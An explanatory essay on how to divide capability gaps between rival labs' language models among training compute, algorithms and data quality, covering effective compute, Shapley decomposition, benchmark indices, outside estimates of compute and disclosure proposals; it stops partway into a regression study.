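# Why One AI Lab's Model Beats Another's: Separating Compute, Algorithms and Data

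## What a capability gap is and how it can be divided

A capability gap is the difference in measured performance between two large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The usual explanations are that the leading lab has more computing power, better methods or better data. Sometimes a lab has also trained its model on the outputs of a rival's model.

If computing power determines which lab has the better model, a company or country that cannot buy enough chips will stay behind however clever its researchers are, but if methods determine it, a rival can catch up by reading papers and hiring the right people. The question drew wide attention in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's model o1 within months and with less training compute. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the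 industry, opens with that puzzle. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) contrasts scale with "secret sauce", meaning proprietary techniques that give one firm a lasting advantage.

### Compute, algorithms and data

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Pre-training takes a huge amount of text, split into word fragments called tokens, and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Post-training covers all later training. Developers train the model on worked examples and on human judgements of its answers, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training procedure rewards success. Heavy use of reinforcement learning produced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

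Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. For pre-training there is a handy approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, process the token, and about four more work out the correction. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about two trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

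The formula also shows why the amount of data is not a separate cause from compute. Tokens are already one of its factors, so a lab that doubles the training text for a given model doubles its compute. Data quality is a separate cause because training on a trillion tokens takes the same number of operations whether the text is carefully filtered or raw web pages, yet a model can learn much more from the filtered text. Data quality therefore covers the selection, filtering, mixture and synthesis of the text, but not its amount.

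Algorithms are the model's architecture, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and the rest of the training procedure, including how a lab divides a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more text. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a better way to divide the budget, which other researchers published in 2022, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to four.

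People outside a lab can't easily separate the effects of algorithms from those of data. If a newer model needs less text to reach the same score, the text may have been better, or the model may have made better use of it. Ho and colleagues concede that their statistical model cannot separate these two effects.

What counts as compute is also unclear. The figures people quote normally cover only the training run that produced the released model. They leave out research compute, which is used for experiments, abandoned runs and generating synthetic training data. Labs find better algorithms by running experiments, and a lab with ten times the chips can test more ideas. Some of what looks like an advantage in algorithms may therefore be an indirect result of having more compute.

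### Effective compute

Performance rises with compute in a fairly regular way. On a suitable scale, each tenfold increase in training compute adds roughly the same amount of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write the relationship as

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the steepness of the climb and b reflects the quality of the recipe, meaning algorithms and data together.

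A better recipe shifts this line. For example, a lab that cleans up its training data reaches a given level with less compute. The efficiency factor is the old compute requirement divided by the new one, so if the new recipe needs a third of the compute, the factor is 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency factor, which is how much compute the old recipe would have needed to do as well.

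Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log(effective compute) = log(training compute) + log(efficiency factor)

Capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so logarithms are the natural unit for dividing a gap. Suppose one lab has 10 times the compute of another and a recipe that is 5 times as efficient. Its effective compute is 50 times as large. In base-10 logarithms, the gap is 1.70, with 1.00 from compute and 0.70 from the recipe, so compute accounts for 1.00/1.70, or 59%, of it. One can divide the efficiency factor further into factors for algorithms and data quality, which adds a term to the sum.

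The sum depends on the efficiency factor being the same at every scale, so that the old line and the new one run parallel. For some innovations, the factor changes with scale. In one set of experiments described in Epoch AI's essay, the advantage of the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, over the older LSTM grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as compute rose thirtyfold. Distillation, which is training on a stronger model's outputs, also does not fit the definition neatly. It lets a small model use a fraction of the compute to reach a level that a larger one has already attained, but the saving depends on the larger model already existing and does not carry over to levels that no model has reached yet.

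### When the causes interact

In an invented example, Lab A has 10 times Lab B's training compute and an algorithm that B lacks. The algorithm multiplies effective compute by 2 at B's scale and by 5 at A's. Measured against B's recipe, A's effective compute is therefore 10 × 5 = 50 times B's. How much of that lead comes from compute?

If we start from B's position and add compute first, compute contributes a factor of 10, or 59% of the gap in logarithms, and the algorithm then contributes a factor of 5. If we add the algorithm first, it contributes only a factor of 2 at B's scale, which leaves a factor of 25 for compute. Compute's share rises to 82% because it now includes the increase in the algorithm's contribution from 2 to 5.

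| Order of adding | Credited to compute | Credited to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 10× (59%) | 5× (41%) |
| Algorithm first | 25× (82%) | 2× (18%) |
| Average of the two orders | 71% | 29% |

Neither order is more natural than the other. The standard solution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint undertaking among its partners. It is the average of a cause's contribution over every possible order. Two causes have two possible orders, and three, such as compute, algorithms and data quality, have six. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* that economists like it because it is the only method with all four of these properties: the shares add up exactly to the whole, the order makes no difference, a cause with no effect gets nothing,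 and the shares behave linearly when one rescales or combines outcomes.

The worked example also shows how the averaging treats an interaction. A's lead of 1.70 consists of 1.00 that the compute would bring alone, 0.30 that the algorithm would bring alone at B's scale, and 0.40 that exists only because A has both. The Shapley method assigns half of the 0.40 to each cause as a rule of fairness, and no experiment on either lab could establish that half of it belongs to compute.

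The objection is old in biology, where people long argued over how much genes and environment each contribute to a trait. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to measure their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick. Lewontin's wider point was that the usual remedy changes the question to how much of the *variation* in a population is associated with each cause. The answer depends on which cases are in the population, and it doesn't explain any individual case.

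When causes interact, no single percentage is the true one, and a careful analyst would give the range from 59% to 82% along with the average. But questions about a particular change do have definite answers. If B got the algorithm, through a publication or a departing engineer, its effective compute would double and A's lead would shrink from 50-fold to 25-fold. If B got as many chips as A and kept its own recipe, the lead would shrink to 5-fold. Someone making a decision about chips or secrecy needs these numbers, and can't work them out from the statement that compute accounts for 71% of the gap.

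### Measuring the gap itself

The simplest measure of capability is a single benchmark, a fixed set of test problems scored as a percentage. Percentages are awkward for dividing a gap among its causes because scores follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. They stay near zero while the problems are too hard, climb steeply, then flatten near 100%. Mertens and colleagues therefore convert each score to log-odds, the logarithm of the share right over the share wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, they found that ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. At that rate, with scores corrected for guessing, a lead of 55% over 50% corresponds to about 1.8 times the effective compute, and a lead of 95% over 90% to about 9 times.

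Single benchmarks also stop distinguishing the best models, often within months, as those models approach full marks. Combined indices avoid this by pooling many tests. The one that appears most often in work on capability gaps is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies the method of the *Rosetta Stone* paper. It uses item response theory, a statistical approach developed for testing people. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes it as a family of models that relate an unobservable trait to observable responses. A pupil who solves hard questions is probably able, and a question that only able pupils solve is probably hard, so with a big enough table of results one can estimate ability and difficulty together.

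In the version of Ho, Denain and colleagues, each AI model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

predicted score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model one unit above it should score 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if the slope is 3. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The missing scores are tolerable as long as enough models have taken several of the same tests, since these overlaps link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones. The fit doesn't use release dates or compute, so plotting capability against compute afterwards isn't circular.

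The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and it includes only models with at least four benchmark results. It refits the whole index as new results come in, so a model's score can change without a retest. These changes can be as large as the gap between two leading models. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166, a difference equal to Astra's earlier lead. Epoch moved the index to a Bayesian model in 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the new model gives better-justified error ranges and allows direct comparisons between models.

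The choice of tests also affects the measured gap. True item response theory works from individual questions, whereas the ECI uses each benchmark's average score. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

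A single overall score also obscures specialization, which can help identify the causes of a gap. In Lee's comparison, Astra led overall but scored 164 on software engineering to Fable 5.1's 167. All of a model's scores come from the same total training compute, so a difference in that total alone cannot explain why the lead changes from one subject to another. This suggests that the labs differed in their data and post-training, or in how they divided compute among skills.

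Converting a gap on the index into a gap in effective compute requires the steepness k. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168 on the paper's own scale (with natural logarithms), and the separate values ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. The ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other. With the average k, first and tenth place differ by a factor of 3.3 in effective compute, and across the range of k values the factor runs from 2.7 to 5.3. The result is therefore sensitive to k, and twelve models from one company are weak evidence for its value.

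Many comparisons instead measure the gap as a lag in months, the time since the frontier (the best score by anyone) was at the trailing model's current level. Because new models raise the frontier in jumps, a frontier model seldom has exactly the right score. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counting from the next frontier model above the trailing one makes the lag too short, and counting from the next one below makes it too long. It favors fitting smooth trend lines and comparing those.

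How many months a gap in points represents depends on how fast the frontier is rising. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 a year for models without reasoning. An 8-point gap is about seven months at the faster pace and sixteen at the slower. Yet Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by 8 points, but only four months, on average. One likely reason is that the frontier does not rise steadily. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 in November 2026, was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. When the frontier rises faster, the same gap in capability amounts to fewer months.

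The lag also varies by subject. In cybersecurity, the top open-weight model matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Release dates also reflect decisions unrelated to capability. A lab that holds back a finished model for three months adds three months to its apparent lag. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind US models since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. That figure includes any such delays on either side.

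### The field's progress and one lab's lead

Much of the evidence on compute and algorithms concerns why language models in general have improved. The same explanation can be badly wrong when applied to why one lab's model is ahead of another's today.

In one of the most careful studies of the field as a whole, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used Shapley values to estimate where gains in predicting text came from. Across about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023, they attributed 60–95% of the gains to scaling up compute and 5–40% to better algorithms. These shares don't show how much of a leading lab's lead comes from chips, because the inputs to the study's preferred equation are the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the date of publication. If two labs publish equally large models in the same month, trained on equal amounts of text, the equation gives both the same prediction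 and treats any difference between them as noise. An earlier paper by the Epoch AI essay's author assumed that software quality is the same across all labs at any point in time, an assumption the essay calls "clearly false".

The transformer accounts for a large part of the field's progress since 2017, but for none of the gap between two labs that use the same version of it at the same scale. A technique that one lab keeps secret may account for its whole lead this year but very little of a decade's progress. Mertens and colleagues therefore include separate terms in their equation for shared progress, each developer's own advantage, and whatever is peculiar to a single model.

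Compute can explain much more of the field's progress over time than of the gap between two rival models. The compute used to train language models grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, according to an estimate used by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, and growth on that scale will dominate almost any account of the period. Rivals in the same year may differ in compute by a factor of only two or three, and if they used the same amount, compute explains none of the gap.

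## How much compute a model used: disclosed figures and outside estimates

Because rival models may differ in compute by only a factor of two or three, comparing them requires accurate compute figures. Developers of the leading models mostly keep these figures private, so most of the public ones are outsiders' estimates.

Many of these estimates come from Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 machine learning models. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a page that charts the database, describes how Epoch AI determines training compute. Epoch AI uses the developer's reported total if there is one. Otherwise, it prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training text. If those aren't known, it works from the chips used and how long they ran, or from the cost of training. As a last resort, it estimates compute from that of other models with similar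 benchmark scores.

### Counting operations and counting chips

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a good model to practice on, because DeepSeek published what both of the better methods need. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, a network split into many parts of which only a few work on any one token. About 37 billion parameters are active for each token. According to the company's technical report, the training text came to 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula for pre-training then gives

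6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The formula should include only the active parameters. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high. Outsiders may not know a closed model's active or total parameter count.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is how many operations per second a chip can do if it never has to pause. Utilization is the fraction of this speed that a training run achieves, often 30–50% for large runs. Chips fall short of peak speed because they have to wait for data from memory or from each other, and because breakdowns interrupt the run.

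DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training on Nvidia's H800, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. An H800 can do about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so at full speed the chips would have done 9.5 × 10^24 operations in that time. The first method gave 3.3 × 10^24, or 35% of this. That is an ordinary utilization, so the two sets of published numbers are consistent. An outsider who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed a utilization between 30% and 50% would have estimated 2.8 to 4.7 × 10^24, which is close enough for most purposes.

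DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast. Utilization was only about 17% of the chip's 8-bit peak speed. An outsider who knew the exact GPU-hours but assumed 35% utilization of that peak would have overestimated the compute by a factor of two.

### Inference from prices, speed and scores

For most closed models, the developer publishes neither set of inputs. But it sells access to the model, usually at a price per token, and anyone can measure how fast the model produces text. Both price and speed are clues to the model's size, because producing a token involves a calculation with every active parameter. An analyst can subtract a guessed profit margin from the price, work out how much chip time the remainder would buy, and estimate how big a model could produce a token in that time.

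This gives an estimate of the active parameters but not of the training text. The analyst therefore also assumes a ratio of tokens to parameters, on the theory that a competent lab divides its compute sensibly between the two. If the ratio is r, the formula becomes

training compute ≈ 6 × r × parameters²

An error in the estimated size is therefore squared. If the model is half as big as the analyst thinks, the compute is a quarter of the estimate.

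This kind of inference got a rare test in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some considerably less. He added that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN relayed a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

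In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov said he was revising his estimate of the compute used in the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models. His earlier estimate was about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, based on 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. His new guess of 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the earlier figure.

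Anthropic's prices hadn't changed in the meantime. To make a smaller model fit the same prices, Nesov assumed that the company's chips run less efficiently when serving customers, at perhaps 40% of their peak instead of 60–70%. The prices are therefore compatible with two compute figures that differ by a factor of four, and customers can't tell from anything they see which is right. McCandlish's statement doesn't resolve this either, because it covers "most" of the year's models without naming them. Nesov points out that the largest, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could well have used more than 10^26.

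Estimating compute from benchmark scores is less suited to explaining a capability gap, because it assumes that the model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as others do. If a lab has found a recipe that needs a third of the usual compute, an analyst who infers compute from the scores will credit the lab with three times as much as it used, and will then conclude that its recipe is average. The estimate may still be useful for tracking the industry's total compute, but it can't count as evidence that compute explains the lead, because the method already assumes that it does.

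### Two estimates of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without giving its size, training text or compute. Two groups of researchers have since used very different figures for it.

In their regression study, Mertens and colleagues use 10^27.6 FLOP (about 4 × 10^27) as GPT-4.5's training compute, nearly 5,000 times that of Llama 2 70B. They calculate compute for all their models as 6 × parameters × tokens, but OpenAI has disclosed neither number for GPT-4.5, so both inputs must be guesses.

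Epoch AI set out to estimate the cost of training the same model. It worked from the number of chips and the length of the run because it judged the evidence for these to be better than the evidence for the number of operations. It used satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and another outside estimate to put the cluster at between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It estimated that the run probably lasted from May to September 2024, with a range of 90 to 165 days.

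Epoch AI used these inputs to estimate a cost in dollars, but they also give the number of operations. An H100 has about the same peak speed as an H800, and 35% is a reasonable utilization.

| | H100 chips | Days | Training compute at 35% utilization | The MIT figure is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 40,000 | 90 | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 37 times |
| High end | 100,000 | 165 | 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 8 times |

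The real disagreement is, if anything, larger than the table suggests, because Epoch AI gave separate ranges for the chips and the days, and the true values are unlikely to both be at the low end or both at the high end.

The lower estimate is much more believable. If 100,000 H100s had run nonstop at full speed for 165 days, they would have done 1.4 × 10^27 operations with 16-bit numbers, about a third of the MIT figure. They would still have fallen short at the doubled speed for 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's chip count would be too low if OpenAI also used other sites. But OpenAI would have needed about 800,000 H100s to reach 4 × 10^27 operations in 165 days at 35% utilization. Renting them at $2 an hour each would have cost more than $6 billion, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on all its research and training compute in 2024.

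A careful academic study seems to have used a compute figure that is at least several times too high for its best-performing model. The analysis required a figure, and there was no official number to check it against.

### What the labs disclose

Public information about training compute has become worse since GPT-4.5. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026) presents the Our World in Data chart of training compute, which colors each dot by the source of its value. Most of the dots are Epoch AI's indirect estimates, which can be off by a factor of 30 or more, and only a minority are developer-reported figures.

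A companion article, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026), adds that half of the notable models are missing from the chart because researchers could not even estimate their compute. The missing models are mainly frontier models. The article also includes a timeline of the leading models, none of which has a figure from its developer. Almost none of those from the last year has an outside estimate either.

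By September 2025, Epoch AI had identified over 30 models that it believed used more than 10^25 FLOP, according to a version of its database page, *Data on AI Models*, from that month. Placing a model above a threshold requires only a lower bound, so it is easier than estimating the model's compute. Epoch AI had also estimated by then, in its work on OpenAI's spending, that GPT-4o used between 1 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

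Reported figures also come disproportionately from labs that publish their models' parameters. These labs usually reveal the model's size, and often the number of training tokens, so estimates for models from DeepSeek or Meta tend to be good, while those for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are poor or absent. An analyst who keeps only the models with reliable figures compares the open labs with each other and leaves out the companies whose lead most needs explaining.

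In late 2026 two leading labs began to publish figures for pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and noted that labs rarely share such data. McCandlish's statement about 10^26 FLOP came the same day.

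Loss figures measure how good the trained model is, which compute and recipe are supposed to explain. OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. More compute, better algorithms or cleaner data could each cause such an acceleration, and the loss figures alone can't show which did. They are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI measured its loss on its own code, and some text is easier to predict, so a lower loss from another lab on different text wouldn't show that its model was better.

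McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to improved algorithms. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, but conceded that it cannot see their data. The claim about Anthropic's own progress deserves weight because the company knows how much compute it used. To compare itself with its rivals, however, it has to estimate their compute from outside.

### What counts as training compute

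Even if every lab published the compute total for each model, the figures would need interpreting, because labs now use compute in ways that a single sum doesn't describe well.

For years, one could ignore the training compute used outside pre-training. In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI estimates that pre-training once made up 90–99% of the total. Reinforcement learning for reasoning changed this. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was probably built on GPT-4o, with extra training that Epoch AI estimates took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Part of the gain came from letting the model think for longer when it answers, rather than from training. Epoch AI thinks the same amount of additional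 pre-training would have made almost no difference.

GPT-4o and o1 used nearly the same total compute, so a calculation based on the totals will credit nearly all of the difference in their performance to a better recipe. This is correct under the usual definitions, but it would hide from a rival that o1 needed a modest amount of a particular kind of compute.

The split between pre-training and reasoning training is even harder to estimate than the total. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that reasoning training took anywhere from 1% to 30% of the base model's compute. According to the article with Google DeepMind, compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, while compute for pre-training grew four- to fivefold a year. If this went on for long, reasoning training would overtake pre-training, and an estimate based on parameters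 and pre-training tokens would miss more than half of the total. The missing part is hard to add because in reinforcement learning a model writes many long attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and may then be trained on only some of them.

Labs also spend compute on models that help train the one they release. Generating synthetic training text for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took a stronger model about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, though phi-4 is an extreme case. The compute for reward models, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, usually goes uncounted too. The EU's AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic data, but the Biden administration's executive order on AI, since revoked, did not. Epoch AI also leaves it out of its totals.

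Distillation can make a much larger difference. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from, called the teacher, and needed only 3% as much compute to train. Counting the teacher's training as well raises DistilBERT's total about 34-fold. That difference is as large as the error in a poor outside estimate, yet a lab could honestly report either figure. Always counting the teacher doesn't solve the problem, because if a lab uses one large model to train five small ones, adding the teacher's compute to each counts the same operations five times.

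The best-known claim is that DeepSeek-V3 cost about $6 million. DeepSeek reported a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at $2 an hour. But Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that DeepSeek produced V3 partly by distilling its more powerful reasoning model R1, and that this figure leaves out the compute spent on R1. Even if the GPU-hours are accurate, comparing the figure with a rival's full development budget can mislead.

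The right count depends on the question. The narrow count is right for judging whether another lab could repeat the final run, given the same data and teacher models. An estimate of the compute needed to start from nothing should include the teachers and the synthetic data, and probably the failed experiments. Comparing one lab's narrow count with another's broad count answers neither question, and it is an easy mistake to make when it is unclear what a published total includes.

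### How compute errors carry into attributions

Researchers don't observe the efficiency of a lab's recipe directly. They observe the capability gap, convert it into a ratio of effective compute, and divide by the ratio of training compute:

efficiency ratio = effective compute ratio ÷ training compute ratio

The compute ratio is the denominator of the efficiency ratio, so any error in it throws off the efficiency ratio by the same factor. If an analyst overstates the compute ratio by a factor of 30, the efficiency ratio comes out 30 times too low.

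A plausible error in an outside estimate of training compute can reverse the conclusion about which lab has the better researchers. Suppose Lab A's model is ahead of Lab B's by the equivalent of 10 times the effective compute, and an outsider estimates that A also used 10 times the training compute. The efficiency ratio is then 1, so the labs' recipes seem equally good and compute explains the whole gap. Now suppose the estimated compute ratio is off by a factor of 30. If A really used 300 times B's compute, its recipe is one-thirtieth as efficient as B's. If A used only a third of B's compute, its recipe is 30 times as efficient, and compute explains none of its lead.

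The accuracy labels in Epoch AI's database let us estimate how bad this is in practice. Our World in Data gives them as 90% ranges, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten. Comparing two models involves two estimates, and both can be wrong. If their errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the uncertainty in the ratio is √2 times as wide on that scale as the uncertainty for a single model.

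| Epoch AI's label | Typical basis | Range for one model | Range for the ratio of two such models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Developer reports the chips and days | 3 times either way | about 5 times either way |
| Likely | Detailed leak, or size of a known data center | 10 times either way | about 26 times either way |
| Speculative | Models of similar capability | 31 times either way | about 130 times either way |

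Based on the average slope that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated, the ten best models of late 2025 were within a factor of about 3.3 of each other in effective compute. A ratio of two models' compute can be off by more than that, even when both estimates are rated "confident". So no one outside the labs can use the available data on closed models to determine how much of the gap between first and tenth place comes from compute.

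Estimation errors matter less when the gap between models is large. If one model has 1,000 times the effective compute of another, even a 26-fold error leaves much of the comparison valid. Some errors also cancel. If an analyst assumes 40% utilization for two labs and both achieve 30%, each estimate is too high by a third, but their ratio is still correct. It is therefore better to estimate both models by the same method, since an operation count for one and a price-based guess for the other will not share errors.

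Averaging over many models reduces random errors in the compute estimates. But if an outsider overestimates the compute of every closed OpenAI model, perhaps by assuming too many training tokens, the analysis will rate OpenAI's recipe as less efficient than it is, and adding more OpenAI models will only make that wrong answer look more precise. McCandlish's remark that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's compute suggests that such one-sided errors occur. If he is right, studies that relied on the high estimates underrated Anthropic's methods and data.

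Replacing the MIT compute figure for GPT-4.5 with the one from Epoch AI's inputs, for example, raises the model's estimated efficiency by a factor of 8 to 37. Mertens and colleagues found that, allowing for release dates, GPT-4.5 ranks lower in compute efficiency among OpenAI's models than Llama 2 70B does among Meta's. That may be true, but an overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute could produce the same finding even if the two models ranked equally high within their own companies.

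### What regulators receive, and proposals to publish more

Ritchie argues that companies must know their training compute because they need it for regulatory reporting, and that a few regulators can therefore see figures that are unavailable to researchers and the public.

Several laws use compute to decide which models they cover. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the threshold as 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below the threshold in those two states. McCandlish said the company has recommended lowering it to 10^25 since June 2026, IT之家 reported. But thresholds are too coarse to help much in estimating how much of a capability gap comes from compute, because two models above 10^25 FLOP could still differ in compute by a factor of 50.

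The EU's AI Act requires developers to include training compute in their technical documentation. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and demand documentation from developers. This gives officials a way to get the figures, but it doesn't put them in a public dataset that researchers could use to compare labs.

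The simplest proposal is for developers to publish how much compute they used. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute*, which introduces an opinion piece in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, asked researchers to do this routinely, partly so that others could tell improvements due to scale from those due to new algorithms. Bachler wants publication to be compulsory, and points out that it would take no preparation because the companies already have the data. They keep it secret because a rival who knew a lab's compute could work out how good its training recipe was, and so whether it was worth copying. McCandlish acknowledged this drawback but judged that the subject had become too important for continued secrecy.

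*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) suggests that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The aim is to make it possible to slow AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) works out a version in which each company logs every workload with its GPU-hours, chip type and the model involved. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat.

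An error of 6% would be far smaller than a factor of 30, but these schemes measure what share of a company's chips went to research or to customers. Publishing that share would help people compare the labs' total resources. It would not reveal how many operations went into a particular model unless the auditors also released part of the underlying log.

Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's article, doubted that published totals would be comparable. He objected that companies would count FLOP in different ways, and that an operation on the A100, an older Nvidia chip, is not worth the same as one on Nvidia's newer NVL72 systems. The second objection is weaker, because training a given model takes the same number of multiplications on either chip. Newer hardware does them faster and more cheaply, which matters when comparing budgets or GPU-hours. However, precision can differ, because newer chips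 make it attractive to train with 8-bit or even smaller numbers, and an 8-bit operation is less exact than a 16-bit one. Epoch AI does not adjust for this.

Lacker is right that the conventions vary. Epoch AI counts a multiplication combined with an addition as two operations, and a company that counted it as one would report half as much. Such discrepancies are mostly around a factor of two, which would matter when comparing closely matched labs but is small next to the current uncertainty. The larger danger is that one company counts the compute used for teacher models and synthetic data while another leaves it out.

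Labs' compute figures would be easier to compare if they came with a breakdown instead of a single total. Casper and colleagues propose that developers submit an itemized report that auditors can check, with a separate entry for each activity in data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning and testing. Each entry would show the calculation and explain any estimates or exemptions. They acknowledge that this would burden companies and create a security risk, since regulators would hold sensitive information. If companies published even the main entries, along with the number format they used, a researcher could add up each lab's compute under the same rules.

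## Regressions across hundreds of models

Compute figures this uncertain can't show why one closed model beats another, but random errors matter less when many models are pooled. A regression over several hundred models can estimate how much performance usually varies with compute, release date and developer. The most direct study of this kind, by Mertens and colleagues at MIT, covers 809 models without reasoning training, released between October 2022 and March 2025, and gives each major developer its own term.

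### The data and the equation

The study measures performance by the score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing. Most of the scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face tested open-weight models under uniform conditions until March 2025. The leaderboard didn't include closed models, so the researchers added scores from TIGER Lab, which created MMLU-Pro, although developers had reported some of these themselves. The researchers looked up token counts by hand in release papers and on developers' pages. The leading closed labs don't publish token counts, so for their models the study relies on estimates from *Models Table*, a list on the website LifeArchitect.AI.

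The data come from far fewer than 809 large training runs. Many entries on the leaderboard are fine-tuned models, which means someone took a finished model and trained it a little further. In the study, 770 leaderboard models derive from 211 base models, and each is assigned the token count of its base. If a small company fine-tunes one of Meta's Llama models, the result counts as the small company's work, even though it was built with Meta's compute and much of Meta's recipe.

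The regression breaks each model's result into five parts:

log-odds of score = constant + β × log10(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The slope β, estimated at 0.789, is the increase in log-odds from a tenfold increase in compute. The period effect is the average advantage, at equal compute, of models from a later period over those released before October 2023. It represents methods and data that spread through the field. The developer effect is the average advantage of one company's models over those of small developers, after adjusting for compute and period. The residual is what these terms leave unexplained for a single model.

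An effect in log-odds means little by itself, so the researchers convert it into the extra compute that would have raised the score by the same amount:

efficiency factor = 10^(effect ÷ β)

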